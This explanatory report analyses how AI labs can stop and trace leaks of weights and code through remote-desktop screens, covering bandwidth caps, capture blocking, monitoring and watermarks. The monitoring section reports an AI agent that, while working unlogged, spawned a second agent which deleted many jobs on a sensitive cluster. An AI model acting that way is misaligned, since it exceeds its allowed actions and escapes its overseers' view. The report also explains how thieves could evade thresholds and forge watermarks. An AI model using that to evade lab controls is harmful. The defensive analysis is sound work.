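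A lab that relies on an egress limit should check that the limit counts remote-desktop traffic. Someone might have exempted that traffic because it is heavy and legitimate, but data leaked through programmed display would leave as part of it.

The table shows how long it would take to extract different files if a lab capped each session at an average of 500 kbit/s.

| File | Size | Time at 500 kbit/s |
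|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's weights | 1.56 TB | 289 days |
| K3's weights, heavily compressed | 0.4 TB | 74 days |
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 2 GB | 9 hours |
| Adapter with 56 million parameters | 112 MB | 30 minutes |
| About 50,000 lines of code | 2 MB | 32 seconds |

If the lab had a 2 percent chance of noticing the copying each day, a thief would finish the 289-day copy less than 1 percent of the time and the 74-day copy about 22 percent of the time. The cap is useful for large models, but it hardly protects code.

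The period over which the lab calculates the average also matters. Over a full day, 500 kbit/s gives an allowance of 5.4 GB. Spread over eight working hours, that is 1.5 Mbit/s, the rate Microsoft recommends for light users, so many researchers would barely notice the cap. But a session that can reach 20 Mbit/s could use up the whole allowance, which is more than enough for a 2 GB model, in 36 minutes. An hourly average reduces the allowance to 225 MB. Capturing the 2 GB model would then take about nine hours, but capturing the adapter would still take only 45 seconds.

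A lab also needs a limit for the whole network, in case an intruder controls many sessions. That limit can't replace the individual ones, because it has to be high enough for everyone's combined traffic. A thousand researchers averaging 500 kbit/s together use 500 Mbit/s, and a thief who could use all of that would be able to copy K3's weights in about seven hours.

Monitoring can catch some of what the caps allow through. Someone editing code produces short bursts of traffic when they scroll or switch windows, while programmed display produces a high, steady rate. A lab could raise an alert whenever a session stays above 1 Mbit/s for ten minutes, although at least 75 MB would have left by then and ordinary video would also trigger it. A session that runs just below its cap for hours without anyone investigating is a sign that the monitoring has failed. The security team can test this by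 staging a leak of random data and timing the response.

### Whether compression allows tighter limits

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that labs could set stricter egress limits on the answers their models send to users. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a lab that compresses its legitimate traffic can lower the limit without cutting off its users. In the paper's tests on chatbot conversations, a language model shrank text to 18 percent of its original size, or 9 percent after the researchers adapted the model to the topic.

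They also suggest restricting the most capable models to yes-or-no answers of one bit each. A weaker model would ask the questions and write the full reply. With ten such answers, the weaker model solved 7 to 72 percent of the problems that previously only the stronger model had solved, depending on the test. But on the easier tests, most of the improvement came from the weaker model rechecking its own work.

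The argument applies only partly to remote desktops, because they send pictures. Reading a new 4,000-character page every 10 seconds takes 3.2 kbit/s as plain text, while Microsoft estimates that working in Word over a remote desktop takes 100 to 150 kbit/s. A lab that gave researchers a text-only connection could lower the cap at least 30-fold, and sending out K3's weights at 3.2 kbit/s would take more than 120 years. But researchers would lose their charts, and the endpoint would receive text that a thief could save without transcription errors.

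Compression also helps thieves. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to a model could use their methods to take more information per bit. If a thief could compress 2 MB of code to a tenth of its size, the code would pass through a 500 kbit/s cap in about 3 seconds.

### Blocking screenshots

Since no practical bandwidth cap can protect code, the next step is to stop software from saving what the screen shows. An operating system usually draws each program's window separately, then combines the windows into the picture it sends to the monitor. Screenshot and recording programs request a copy of that picture from the operating system. On Windows, a program can mark its window as excluded from capture. The window still appears on the monitor, but a screenshot shows a black rectangle or whatever was behind the window. A remote-desktop program can exclude its session window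 this way, and the server can refuse connections from programs that don't support the feature. Microsoft offers such a setting for Azure Virtual Desktop.

Blocking screen capture stops ordinary screenshot and recording software. It also prevents accidents, such as a researcher sharing the wrong window in a video call, but it's a nuisance when two colleagues want to look at code together on a call.

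The block works only if the lab can trust the laptop, because the server can request the block but the laptop's operating system has to carry it out. Software with enough control over the laptop can defeat it, so labs need to control what runs there. According to its February report, Anthropic allows only approved software to run on employees' devices, and only approved devices that it manages can log in to systems containing weights. RAND's third level adds periodic inspections in which security staff may take devices apart to look for hidden hardware. Inspectors should also check the monitor and its cable, where a recorder could capture the picture after it leaves the operating system.

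A camera gets around screenshot blocking, because the monitor has to show the page for anyone to read it. Blocking screenshots may therefore achieve very little against a dishonest researcher. It is more useful against malware on an honest researcher's laptop, because a remote intruder usually can't put a camera in the room.

Researchers are unlikely to notice when screenshot blocking fails, because the session would look the same. An update might stop the mark from working, or someone might connect with a program that ignores it. A lab should take a screenshot of a test session on every approved combination of operating system and remote-desktop program, and repeat the test after each update. The server's connection logs should also show whether anyone is using an unapproved program.

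### Controlling the room

To keep cameras and notebooks away from the screen, a lab has to control the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe research areas where people may bring in only company-managed devices. Staff leave phones, personal laptops and wearables in storage outside, and the lab enforces this with physical screening. The lab also checks anyone leaving for drives, printouts and photographs, and may search bags or use a walk-through detector. Staff can connect remotely only from a few offices the lab has approved as secure, not from hotels or coworking spaces.

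If the screening works, these measures stop people from photographing or filming the screen. Exit checks can also catch handwritten notes, but only if guards check notebooks as carefully as phones. Under the clean-desk policy at RAND's third level, staff lock notebooks away when they aren't using them, but they could still take one home. None of these measures prevents people from memorising what they read.

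If guards find no phones in a year, it could mean that everyone follows the rules or that the guards aren't looking properly. A lab can find out by asking some staff to carry test phones past the guards. If the guards find 18 out of 20, the best estimate is that they catch 90 percent, but with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be from 68 to 99 percent.

A privacy filter protects a screen from onlookers. It is a thin sheet that lets light through mainly in one direction, so the screen looks dark from the side. In Perli's experiment, a camera 60 degrees off to one side still received about 8 Mbit/s. A filter would probably block that camera's view, but it doesn't block the view of a phone in the user's own hand. RAND's researchers recommend filters for screens near walkways and in rooms that visitors use. They also recommend covering windows with blinds or films, or blocking the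 view with partitions, and scanning the network for unauthorised devices such as hidden cameras. To check a filter, someone can stand where a visitor would and try to read the screen.

When researchers work from home, no guard checks them for phones. One option is software that uses the laptop's webcam to look for a phone pointed at the screen, then blanks the screen or alerts the security team. An assessor needs to know how often the software misses a phone and how often it raises a false alarm.

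Even a tiny false-alarm rate can cause problems. Suppose the software checks one frame a second. Over an eight-hour day, it checks 28,800 frames for each person, or 5.76 million for 200 researchers. If it wrongly reports a phone in one frame out of every 100,000, the security team will receive about 58 false alarms a day and nearly 1,300 in a month of 22 working days. If one researcher a month photographs the screen, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 will be genuine, and the team may soon stop investigating them. Blanking the screen for a few seconds is more practical than alerting the security team, because a false alarm then only briefly interrupts the researcher.

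A vendor's accuracy score on test images doesn't show how well the software will work in practice. The lab should run its own trials in real home offices, with poor lighting and partly hidden phones, and count missed photographs and false alarms per person per day. The session should also lock whenever the webcam stops supplying a usable picture, because otherwise the software could fail without anyone knowing. Even good software can't detect a camera outside the webcam's view, and it puts employees under constant video surveillance at home, which many would resent and some countries' laws may restrict.

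### Showing less and watching for unusual reading

The only way to prevent people from memorising a secret is not to show it to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this need-to-know approach with a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how it affects a secret training recipe. At a lab without restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second security level, the recipe's owners send her a summary of how its efficiency varies with the data, which is all she needs. At the third, the summary goes through a logged channel, which raises an alert because their team has never sent hers material. The fourth level requires approval from two people, and at the fifth she doesn't know who works on the recipe.

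The more people who have seen the recipe, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose each of them has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 39 percent if 500 people have seen it and 2 percent if 20 have. The disadvantage of limiting access is that Dr. Chen can't spot a mistake in a recipe she has never seen.

Need-to-know access doesn't restrict the people who do need the material, and it weakens if employees keep their old permissions when they change projects. An assessor can compare a project's access list with the list of people who have opened its files in the past three months. If the access list is much longer, the lab is probably giving access to people who no longer need it.

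For people who keep their access, RAND's third level includes software that learns each user's normal behaviour and raises an alert when it changes, for example when someone opens far more files than usual. In a remote session, every keypress and mouse movement passes through the server, so the lab can also measure how quickly someone moves through pages. A 4,000-character page of English takes nearly three minutes to read properly, while someone photographing it might move on after 5 seconds. But engineers also skim when looking for a particular function, so alerts based on speed alone would produce many false alarms. Fast, regular scrolling through files unrelated to the person's project is much more suspicious. Reports suggest that regular page-turning exposed the first TSMC scheme.

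A patient thief could stay below an hourly threshold. Someone taking photographs for 20 minutes a day would view about 240 screens a day, but nearly 5,300 in a month of 22 working days. The lab should count screens viewed over weeks as well as hours. It should also record what appears on the screen separately from what programs read, because an AI coding agent might open thousands of files on a researcher's behalf. No threshold will catch someone who takes four photographs of a configuration file that they open every day for work.

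Gaps in monitoring are hard to notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started a second one, which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. Photographing a screen does no visible damage, so a similar gap could hide a theft indefinitely. In a separate incident that lasted eleven months, a setting that switched off a safety filter also switched off the record of what the filter would have flagged. An assessor should check that switching off an alert leaves a record somewhere else.

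Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It plans to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

### RAND's security levels and the dispute over costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues arrange their controls into five insight security levels. Each level includes all the controls in the levels below it. The table lists the main controls that affect what someone can capture from a screen.

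| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Controls added at this level | Capture routes still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Limits on screen capture; company devices only; formal need-to-know groups; alerts on unusual behaviour; clean desks; covered windows | Photography, hand copying and memory |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their operations | Device-free research areas; privacy filters; remote work only from approved locations; exit screening; two-person access to the most sensitive material | Memory, and anything the screening misses |
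| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No remote work; insights discussed only in secure areas; staff confined to one top-secret project; travel restrictions; possibly housing on site | Mainly memory |

Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, but device-free areas don't appear until level 4. At a level 3 lab that allows remote work, a researcher could still photograph the screen at home. RAND's researchers say the levels are a rough guide and shouldn't serve as a compliance checklist. A lab mainly worried about phones could therefore set up a device-free room for its most sensitive project without adopting the rest of level 4, such as shielding against radio signals.

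The experts RAND consulted disagreed about advanced physical security measures, such as soundproofing and shielded facilities. Some from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether these were necessary or worth the money, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered them essential against states. The disagreement has little bearing on phone bans, which are much cheaper and also work against ordinary insiders.

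Measures that would slow research were also highly controversial. Experts on both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that it would have substantial drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks at a particular organisation. That depends on how valuable the lab's secrets are and how much the restrictions would slow its work.

Anthropic has begun to study the second question. In its May 2026 roadmap, it wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments with extreme security and was running workloads in them to test the effect on productivity. It had also started to introduce some of the necessary controls into its production systems. But it hadn't focused on equally strong physical security, so the prototypes probably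 won't show how much device-free rooms or exit screening would slow researchers down. A lab could find out fairly easily by running one project in a device-free room for a few months.

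## Choosing an on-screen watermark

A researcher working from home can photograph the screen with a phone, however well the lab manages its laptops. An on-screen watermark can show which session a leaked picture came from, though it doesn't prevent the leak. An assessor choosing a watermark has to decide what information it must contain, then check whether software could still read it in a cropped photo taken at an angle.

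### How much the mark must say

A watermark's payload is the number of bits of identifying information it carries. A mark of n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. A lab with 10,000 users needs 14 bits to identify each one, because 13 bits cover only 8,192 people. Recording the minute within a year takes another 20 bits, because a year has 525,600 minutes and 19 bits can number only 524,288. The user and the minute together take 34 bits.

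A lab can use fewer bits. Recording the time to the nearest quarter of an hour takes 16 bits instead of 20. Alternatively, the mark could carry only a session number, which the lab looks up in a log. If 10,000 users each start five sessions a day on 250 working days, they start 12.5 million sessions a year, and 24 bits are enough to number them all. Outsiders also learn nothing from a session number about who works at the lab. But the lab can't use it to identify anyone after deleting the log, or to work out when during the session someone took the picture.

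A hidden mark needs extra bits because the software that reads it will get some of them wrong. Suppose it has a 94 percent chance of reading each bit correctly, independently of the others. The chance of reading all 34 bits of the payload correctly is then 0.94³⁴, or 12 percent. An error-correcting code adds check bits that make any two valid sequences differ in many places, so the software can pick the valid sequence closest to what it read. A BCH code, a common type, can turn 34 bits into 100 and correct up to 10 wrong ones, which raises the chance of recovering the payload to 96 percent. If the software reads only 90 percent of bits correctly, that chance drops to 58 percent, so a small difference in bit accuracy can determine whether a mark is usable.

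### Visible marks in remote-desktop products

Microsoft's *Watermarking in Azure Virtual Desktop* describes a watermark made of faint QR codes repeated across the remote desktop. By default, each code contains a Connection ID, which identifies the session. To find the user, an administrator scans a code in a leaked picture and searches the connection logs for the ID. The ID uses a standard 128-bit format. Numbering a year's sessions would take only 24 bits, but a QR code has plenty of room for 128.

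A setting on the server tells the client (the remote-desktop program on the endpoint) to draw the QR codes, according to the policy text reproduced in *Enable Watermarking for Secure Windows 365 and AVD Experience*, a third-party guide. The server refuses connections from clients that don't support the feature. However, Microsoft lists two kinds of connection that are allowed without a watermark: sessions that deliver a single application instead of a whole desktop, and direct connections that don't go through the Azure service. A lab that relies on the codes should block both.

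Citrix uses readable text, which by default shows the user's name and the remote machine's name in the centre and four corners of the screen, according to its *Session watermark policy settings*. Administrators can add network addresses and the session's start time, or repeat the text across the whole screen. Citrix recommends showing no more than two items, for the reader's sake. A name lets anyone who finds the picture tell whose session it came from without a log, but it also exposes the employee's identity to whoever receives the leak.

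The server appears to draw Citrix's text, since the feature depends on an agent on the remote machine and significantly increases that machine's processor and network use. Citrix's *Text-based session watermark* lists several cases where the text is missing, including in Citrix's own session recordings and when the server uses hardware to compress the entire screen as H.264 or H.265 video. A lab might well choose that compression to make charts and animations smoother. Citrix says the mark is "not a security feature" and doesn't guarantee that it will make every leak traceable.

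VMware explains that in a third product, Horizon, an agent on the remote machine generates the watermark and sends it to the endpoint to display. If the endpoint's software is too old, the agent draws the watermark itself. VMware warns that no watermark appears if the endpoint's software is new and the agent is old. A lab that already tests its screenshot blocking after each update should check the watermark at the same time.

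The monitor shows the watermark whether the server or the endpoint draws it, so the choice makes little difference to a photograph. It matters more if an intruder controls the endpoint, because malware may be able to copy the image before the endpoint adds the mark. If the server draws the mark, every image already contains it when it reaches the endpoint. In both Citrix and Horizon, screenshots that a user takes inside the remote desktop lack the mark. But if file transfer and internet uploads are closed, a saved screenshot can leave only through the display, where the mark covers it again.

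Visible marks also leave gaps. Microsoft's default settings make each QR dot 4 pixels wide and place each code in a box 3.2 times as wide and 1.8 times as high as the code. A code holding this much data could plausibly be 29 dots, or 116 pixels, across, in which case a 1080p screen would show about 25 codes. If the screen holds 50 lines of text, a full-width strip of five lines is too short to contain a complete code, but any strip of about 15 lines contains at least one. Packing the codes more tightly would protect shorter extracts but make the screen more tiring to read. Citrix's five labels leave much larger gaps, so a lab that chooses a text watermark should repeat it across the screen.

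### How a hidden mark works

A hidden mark changes the picture too slightly for most people to notice. Most recent systems work in five steps.

1. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the payload and its check bits into a faint pattern of pixels.
2. Software adds the pattern to the picture. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ScreenMark*, lay theirs over the whole Windows desktop as a nearly transparent window that lets mouse clicks through. It contributes 5 parts in 255 to each pixel, so it can't change a pixel by more than 5 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.
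3. The screen and the camera distort the result through perspective, moiré, changes in brightness and JPEG compression.
4. A decoder, which is a second neural network, estimates each bit from the distorted picture.
5. The error-correcting code repairs the misread bits and returns the payload.

Developers train the encoder and decoder together, applying simulated distortions to the encoder's output before the decoder reads it. Training penalises both misread bits and visible changes to the picture, so the encoder learns patterns that are hard to see but survive the distortions.

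A decoder trained on unrealistic simulated photographs may fail on real ones. *Sim-to-Real* (2025) compares simulated photographs of screens with real ones. It reports that the simulation method used to train StegaStamp, an influential early system, makes pictures too dark, and that the method used for its successor, PIMoG, handles variations in brightness poorly.

### Payload, image quality and accuracy

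In 2020 Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng published StegaStamp, a method for hiding links in printed photographs. In 2022 Fang and colleagues published PIMoG, which they designed for photographs of screens. Researchers still use both as baselines.

The usual measure of image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), given in decibels (dB), where higher is better. At 36 dB, a typical pixel differs from the original by about 4 of the 255 brightness steps. At 27 dB, it differs by about 11, a change people can often see on a plain background.

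The results below come from *Collusion-Resistant Image-Agnostic Watermarking for Multi-Screen Shooting* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the CoMSMark system, and from *NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026). S2R is the system from *Sim-to-Real*. Bit accuracy is the share of bits the decoder read correctly, and guessing would score about 50 percent.

| System | Payload, including any check bits | Image quality | Bit accuracy, photographed from 30 cm |
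|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp (2020) | Usually 100 bits | 27 to 33 dB | 98.9 to 99.9% |
| PIMoG (2022) | Usually 30 bits | 33 to 36 dB | 93.1 to 98.4% |
| S2R | 64 bits | 42 dB | 96.5% |
| CoMSMark (2026) | 100 bits, plus one of 128 screen numbers | 36 dB | 99.9% |
| NiMark (2026) | 1,024 bits | Picture unchanged | 99.5% |

The two groups got different results for the older systems. PIMoG misread 1.6 percent of bits in Chen and colleagues' tests and 6.9 percent in Wu and colleagues'. Without error correction, it would read a 30-bit mark perfectly 62 percent of the time at the first error rate and 12 percent at the second. The groups used different phones and laptops, and perhaps different payloads. A lab should therefore treat a supplier's accuracy figure as a rough guide until it has tested the mark on its own screens.

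Distance and angle had little effect in tests by Chen and colleagues. They photographed screens from 20 to 40 centimetres away and from up to 40 degrees to the side, and every system they tested read at least 98 percent of bits correctly. But they fixed the phone to a tripod and triggered it remotely. A nervous person taking a quick photograph by hand would probably produce a worse picture, and the tests didn't cover photographs taken from across a room.

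NiMark has by far the largest payload, and it stayed accurate at greater distances and angles, misreading 0.6 percent of bits at 60 centimetres and at most 1.3 percent from 60 degrees to the side. But it can't show which user leaked a picture, because it leaves the picture unchanged. Instead, it combines features of the picture with the message to make a key, which it stores separately. In a simplified example, if a feature of the picture is 1 and the message bit is 0, the key records a 1 because they differ. To read the message, the decoder extracts the same feature from a photograph and compares it with the key.

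Zero-watermarking doesn't alter the image, so two researchers who open the same page see identical pixels. A photograph of either screen would match both researchers' keys equally well. The technique can help prove who owns an image, but an assessor who wants to trace a leak can rule it out. That includes *TIACam* (2026), another recent zero-watermarking system, which its developers tested on photographs of screens.

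### Marks on text and code

Most of these experiments used photographs of everyday scenes, which hide a faint pattern well. Researchers at an AI lab mostly look at text on a plain background, where the pattern is easier to see. Chen and colleagues saw blemishes from StegaStamp in the smooth parts of pictures. *TRACE* (2026) reports that StegaStamp kept 98 percent of its bits correct on pages of text that were printed and photographed, but that image quality was only 27 dB.

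Other image-based marks are less distracting but don't survive being photographed. *FontGuard* (Wong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on text. Both had a bit accuracy of at least 97 percent in screenshots, but only about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, in photographs of the screen. A supplier's screenshot results are therefore weak evidence that its mark will survive a phone photo.

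Liang and colleagues' ScreenMark is the closest match to what a lab needs, because it covers whatever the desktop shows. In tests on 1,000 images of real screens, it carried 100 bits at about 42 dB. The researchers also took screenshots with four common tools and cropped them to 400 by 400 pixels, less than 8 percent of a 1080p screen. The decoder still read over 94 percent of bits correctly, enough for the 100-bit code described earlier to recover a 34-bit payload about 96 percent of the time. But the main tests cover screenshots, and ScreenMark's pattern is faint, so a lab can't assume it would survive being photographed with a phone.

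An alternative is to hide the mark in the shapes of the letters. *TRACE* moves the end of a stroke slightly closer to another point in the letter for a 0, or further away for a 1. *CoreMark* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes part of a letter slightly thicker for a 0 or thinner for a 1. *FontGuard* replaces each letter with a version from one of several nearly identical fonts. These methods leave the background unmarked, and a photograph of a full page contains thousands of marked letters.

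These marks work less well on small type. Wong and colleagues photographed text in the Chinese font SimSun on a screen and recovered 85 percent of bits at 12 point, 92 percent at 16 point and 99 percent at 32 point. For English text, Meng and colleagues recovered 95 percent of bits from screenshots at 10 point and all of them at 22 point or larger. *TRACE* recovered 90 to 97 percent at 12 point in three English fonts, but from photographs of printed paper.

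A decoder with 85 percent accuracy can still recover a 34-bit payload if the page repeats it enough times. Suppose each letter carries one bit and the page repeats each of the 34 bits 15 times. If the decoder takes a majority vote on each bit and its errors are independent, it recovers the whole payload 98 percent of the time. That takes 510 letters, or between six and seven full lines of 80 characters. Real errors tend to cluster where a photograph is blurred, so a lab would want more repetition. Code would also need more lines than prose, because many of its lines are short and FontGuard's English version marks only letters and digits, not brackets or punctuation.

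Letter-shape marks would probably be easier to use in finished documents than in a live code editor. A lab can produce a separate copy of a report for each reader, but in an editor, software would have to choose a version of every letter as the researcher types and scrolls. Editors also often show small, coloured text on a dark background, while the documents in *TRACE* and *CoreMark* are mostly dark text on white.

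If the server adds the hidden mark in a remote session, the session's lossy compression may damage the mark before it reaches the monitor. Adding the mark at the endpoint avoids that damage, but malware there may be able to capture the picture without the mark. None of the camera tests above covered a mark that had passed through a remote session.

A lab could fill this gap by asking staff to take 50 handheld photographs of marked code with their own phones during ordinary remote sessions, then counting how many yield the complete payload. If all 50 do, the true success rate under those conditions is probably at least 94 percent. The test should include small type, dark backgrounds and cropped pictures, because a leaker is unlikely to hand over a perfect photograph of the whole screen.

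### Cropping, redrawing and combining pictures

Cropping harms some hidden marks far more than others. In the harshest of Liang and colleagues' three cropping tests on screen images, bit accuracy was 95 percent for ScreenMark, 70 percent for PIMoG and 56 percent for StegaStamp. Yet StegaStamp does very well in photographs of a complete picture, so a single accuracy figure can't show how a mark would perform in a real leak.

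A letter-shape mark can depend on one part of the page. CoreMark, for example, compares the thickness of each letter with the average for one unmarked line. If a crop removed that line, the decoder would probably have trouble reading the mark, even with plenty of marked text left. A lab should ask how small an extract a system can read, and whether the extract can come from any part of the page.

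Image-editing software can also remove marks. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives an example of free AI software removing a visible mark in less than 10 seconds. It argues that hidden marks are riskier to attack because nobody can be certain a mark is gone without access to the decoder. That is a good reason to keep the decoder on a restricted server that only a few investigators can use. Hidden marks may still be easy to damage. AI tools that redraw an entire picture may well disturb a faint pattern, so a lab should include them in its tests.

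Combining pictures from several screens is a newer concern. Chen and colleagues found that someone with captures from many screens showing the same hidden mark could often remove the mark or copy it onto a clean picture. With captures from 100 screens, decoders correctly read 99 percent of the bits in forged PIMoG marks, 93 percent in forged RIHOOP marks and 76 percent in forged StegaStamp marks. In the removal tests, the PIMoG decoder's accuracy was close to chance under most settings.

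Forgery is arguably the more serious problem for a lab, because a forged mark could point to an innocent colleague. But the forged pictures were poor. With 100 screens, a typical pixel in the PIMoG forgeries was about 16 brightness steps away from the original, so an investigator might notice something was wrong.

As a defence, Chen and colleagues give each screen a different pattern, even when the message is the same. Their CoMSMark encoder takes one of 128 screen numbers as an extra input, and its training penalises anything the patterns have in common. The researchers tried to remove and forge marks by combining captures of different pictures from up to 100 screens. The decoder still read about 90 percent of the bits correctly after attempted removal, but only 53 to 56 percent in forged marks, which is close to guessing. At 90 percent accuracy, however, the 100-bit code recovers a 34-bit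 payload only 58 percent of the time. A shorter session number would leave more room for error correction.

The researchers assumed that every screen carried the same copyright message. A lab would normally give each session its own number, so the patterns should have less in common, but the researchers didn't test this. Many captures of a single session could create a similar weakness if its pattern never changed. A buyer should ask whether the pattern varies over time as well as between users.

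### Matching the mark to the threat

The main drawback of a visible mark is that people have to read through it all day. Microsoft recommends trying different opacity settings to find one that leaves the session readable but still lets a phone scan the codes. A lab could limit visible marks to its most sensitive projects and let researchers try several settings before it picks one. Hidden marks bother readers much less, but there is still little evidence that they work on photographs of code. For most labs, it makes sense to start with a visible session code repeated across the screen, then add a hidden mark once it has passed the lab's own tests.

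| Threat | Suitable mark | Main weakness | Cost to the reader's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless sharing of a screenshot | Visible name or session code | Some display settings leave the mark out | Moderate |
| Insider who photographs whole screens | Visible code or text, repeated across the screen | Image editing can remove it | Moderate, and higher with closer spacing |
| Insider who crops or edits the pictures | Both visible and hidden | Small extracts may contain too little of either mark | Moderate |
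| Insider who photographs finished documents | Hidden mark in the letter shapes, different for each reader | Accuracy falls with small type | Low |
| Intruder recording an honest researcher's endpoint | Visible or hidden, if the server adds it | It identifies the victim's session, not the intruder | Low if hidden |
| Several people combining their captures | Both, with a hidden pattern that differs between screens | Chen and colleagues tested the defence only on photographs | Moderate |
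| Retyping, memory, or files copied through programmed display | None | The copy contains no part of the marked picture | None |

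## Tracing a leaked image and judging whether watermarks deter

Suppose a journalist sends an AI lab a photograph of a screen showing one of the lab's secret training configurations. If the photograph contains a watermark, investigators may narrow the search from 10,000 users to one session within minutes. They then have to confirm that they read the watermark correctly and find out who was using the session and who took the photograph.

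### From the picture to a session

Investigators should start by getting the best copy they can. Websites and messaging apps often shrink and recompress pictures, which can destroy a hidden watermark, so it's worth asking the journalist for the original file. Other pictures from the same session give the decoder more chances to read the same code.

The leak may also be fake. In July 2026, someone set up a spoof of the website of Elections Alberta, which runs elections in the Canadian province. Drinkwater (2026), in *Elections Alberta says 'spoof' website's voter info is all fake*, reports that the agency said all the names, addresses and phone numbers on the spoof site were made up. A lab can check a picture against saved versions of the file it appears to show. If the picture includes a line that engineers added on Monday and deleted on Thursday, that suggests the picture is real and was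 taken between those days.

An investigator can scan a visible code with a phone. For a hidden mark, a decoder produces a string of bits, and software finds the user whose assigned code differs from that string in the fewest places. *TRACEMARK* (2026), which tests this method on AI-edited images with 100 registered users, treats a tie between users as a failure. *CLaW* (2026) also requires a minimum number of matching bits before naming a user. A lab should do both, because the closest match may be a poor one.

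The connection log then gives the account, the laptop, and the session's start and end times. Investigators can check whether that session opened the file, and whether door records show the user was in the room. At their fourth security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include biometric locks that record who entered a sensitive area and when. They also recommend storing important logs on media that nobody can overwrite, so an insider can't erase the evidence.

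### The chance of a false match

Even a picture with no mark produces a string of bits, and it may resemble somebody's code by luck. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, gives the formula:

chance of a false match = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that the bits match one particular user's code closely enough, and N is the number of users. When N × p is small, the answer is roughly N × p.

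Suppose the mark has 48 bits and the lab requires at least 44 of them to match. Of the 2⁴⁸ possible strings, 213,053 differ from a given code in four places or fewer, so p is about 1 in 1.3 billion. The survey gives this threshold as an example for 1,000 users, which keeps the chance of a false match below one in a million. With 10,000 users, the chance is about 1 in 130,000.

A lower threshold makes false matches much more likely, but a higher one misses more genuine marks. The last column below assumes that the decoder reads 94 percent of bits correctly.

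| Matching bits required, out of 48 | False match with one user | False match among 10,000 users | Genuine marks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 in 2,800 | 97% | Nearly all |
| 38 | 1 in 32,000 | 27% | Nearly all |
| 40 | 1 in 605,000 | 1.6% | 99.8% |
| 44 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 130,000 | 84% |
| 45 | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 1.5 million | 68% |

Longer marks make it easier to choose how many bits must match. If 75 bits of a 100-bit mark must match, the chance of a false match among 10,000 users is 0.3 percent. For a 48-bit mark, requiring the same proportion (36 bits) raises that chance to 97 percent.

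N must count every code the software compares with the picture. A lab that gives each session its own code might issue 12.5 million a year, and checking all of them at the 44-bit threshold raises the chance of a false match to 0.9 percent. Checking more pictures also raises the risk. A security team might scan 1,000 pictures from the internet, five of which show its screens, and compare each with the codes of 10,000 users. If it accepts any match of at least 40 bits, it should expect about 16 false matches alongside the five genuine ones.

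The formula behind these figures holds only if the bits decoded from an unmarked picture behave like independent coin tosses, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*. A decoder might instead read most pictures of dark code editors as nearly the same string, and the user whose watermark code was closest to that string would repeatedly come under suspicion. A lab can check for this by running the decoder on its own unmarked screens, but finding no false matches in 10,000 pictures would show only that the false-match rate is probably below 1 in 3,300.

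Access logs provide a separate check. If 40 of the 10,000 users opened the configuration, a random false match would land on one of them only 0.4 percent of the time. At the 40-bit threshold, the chance of a false match that also passes this check is about 1 in 15,000. The logs narrow the search from 10,000 people to 40, and the watermark then singles out one of them. If only one person had opened the file, the watermark would add very little.

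### From an account to a person

Film studios have long faced this problem with screeners, the advance copies they send out before awards votes, which carry hidden marks that identify the recipient. In December 2015, a screener of *The Hateful Eight* leaked, and investigators traced it to the copy sent to Andrew Kosove, a film company executive. TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated 'Hateful Eight' Screener to Alcon Executive* reports that Kosove said he had never received it. According to Techdirt's *Hateful Eight Pirated From The Inside, Widely Available*, an office assistant had signed for the disc, and FBI agents visited the company to find out who had handled it.

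The same month, Warner Bros. found pirated copies of *Creed* and *In the Heart of the Sea* with watermarks that pointed to a client of the talent agency Innovative Artists. But Courthouse News reports that, according to the studio's lawsuit, the agency had copied the client's discs to a shared online folder instead of forwarding them. The agency's log showed that more than 20 users had downloaded the films in five days. The watermark gave Warner Bros. its only obvious reason to contact the agency, but the client would have remained the main suspect if the downloads had not been logged. The agency apologised for improper sharing, and they later settled, according to MediaPost's *Warner Bros Settles With Talent Agency Over Leaked DVD Screeners*.

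At an AI lab, a watermark could point to an innocent researcher because malware recorded their screen or because a colleague, visitor or relative photographed it. Someone else might have used their password, as happened at TSMC, or copied their watermark onto another picture. Investigators can search the laptop for malware and use door records to see who else was nearby. If the researcher's session never displayed the page in the picture, forgery is more likely. Glare and moiré suggest someone used a camera, but they don't rule out malware, because an intruder could display a stolen screenshot on another monitor and photograph that.

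An English libel case depended on the difference between an account and its owner. Coleen Rooney suspected that someone was passing her private Instagram posts to *The Sun*. Press Gazette reports that she made sure only Rebekah Vardy's account could see her stories, then posted false ones. In 2019 she announced that the leaks came from "Rebekah Vardy's account". Vardy sued, and the High Court interpreted the announcement as accusing her personally.

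According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' summary of the judgment, *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022), the judge found it likely that Vardy's agent had passed the information to the newspaper, but that Vardy knew about it, condoned it and took an active part. The trap alone couldn't have established Vardy's involvement. The judge also relied on messages between Vardy and her agent, witnesses, and the finding that the loss of their original conversation was deliberate.

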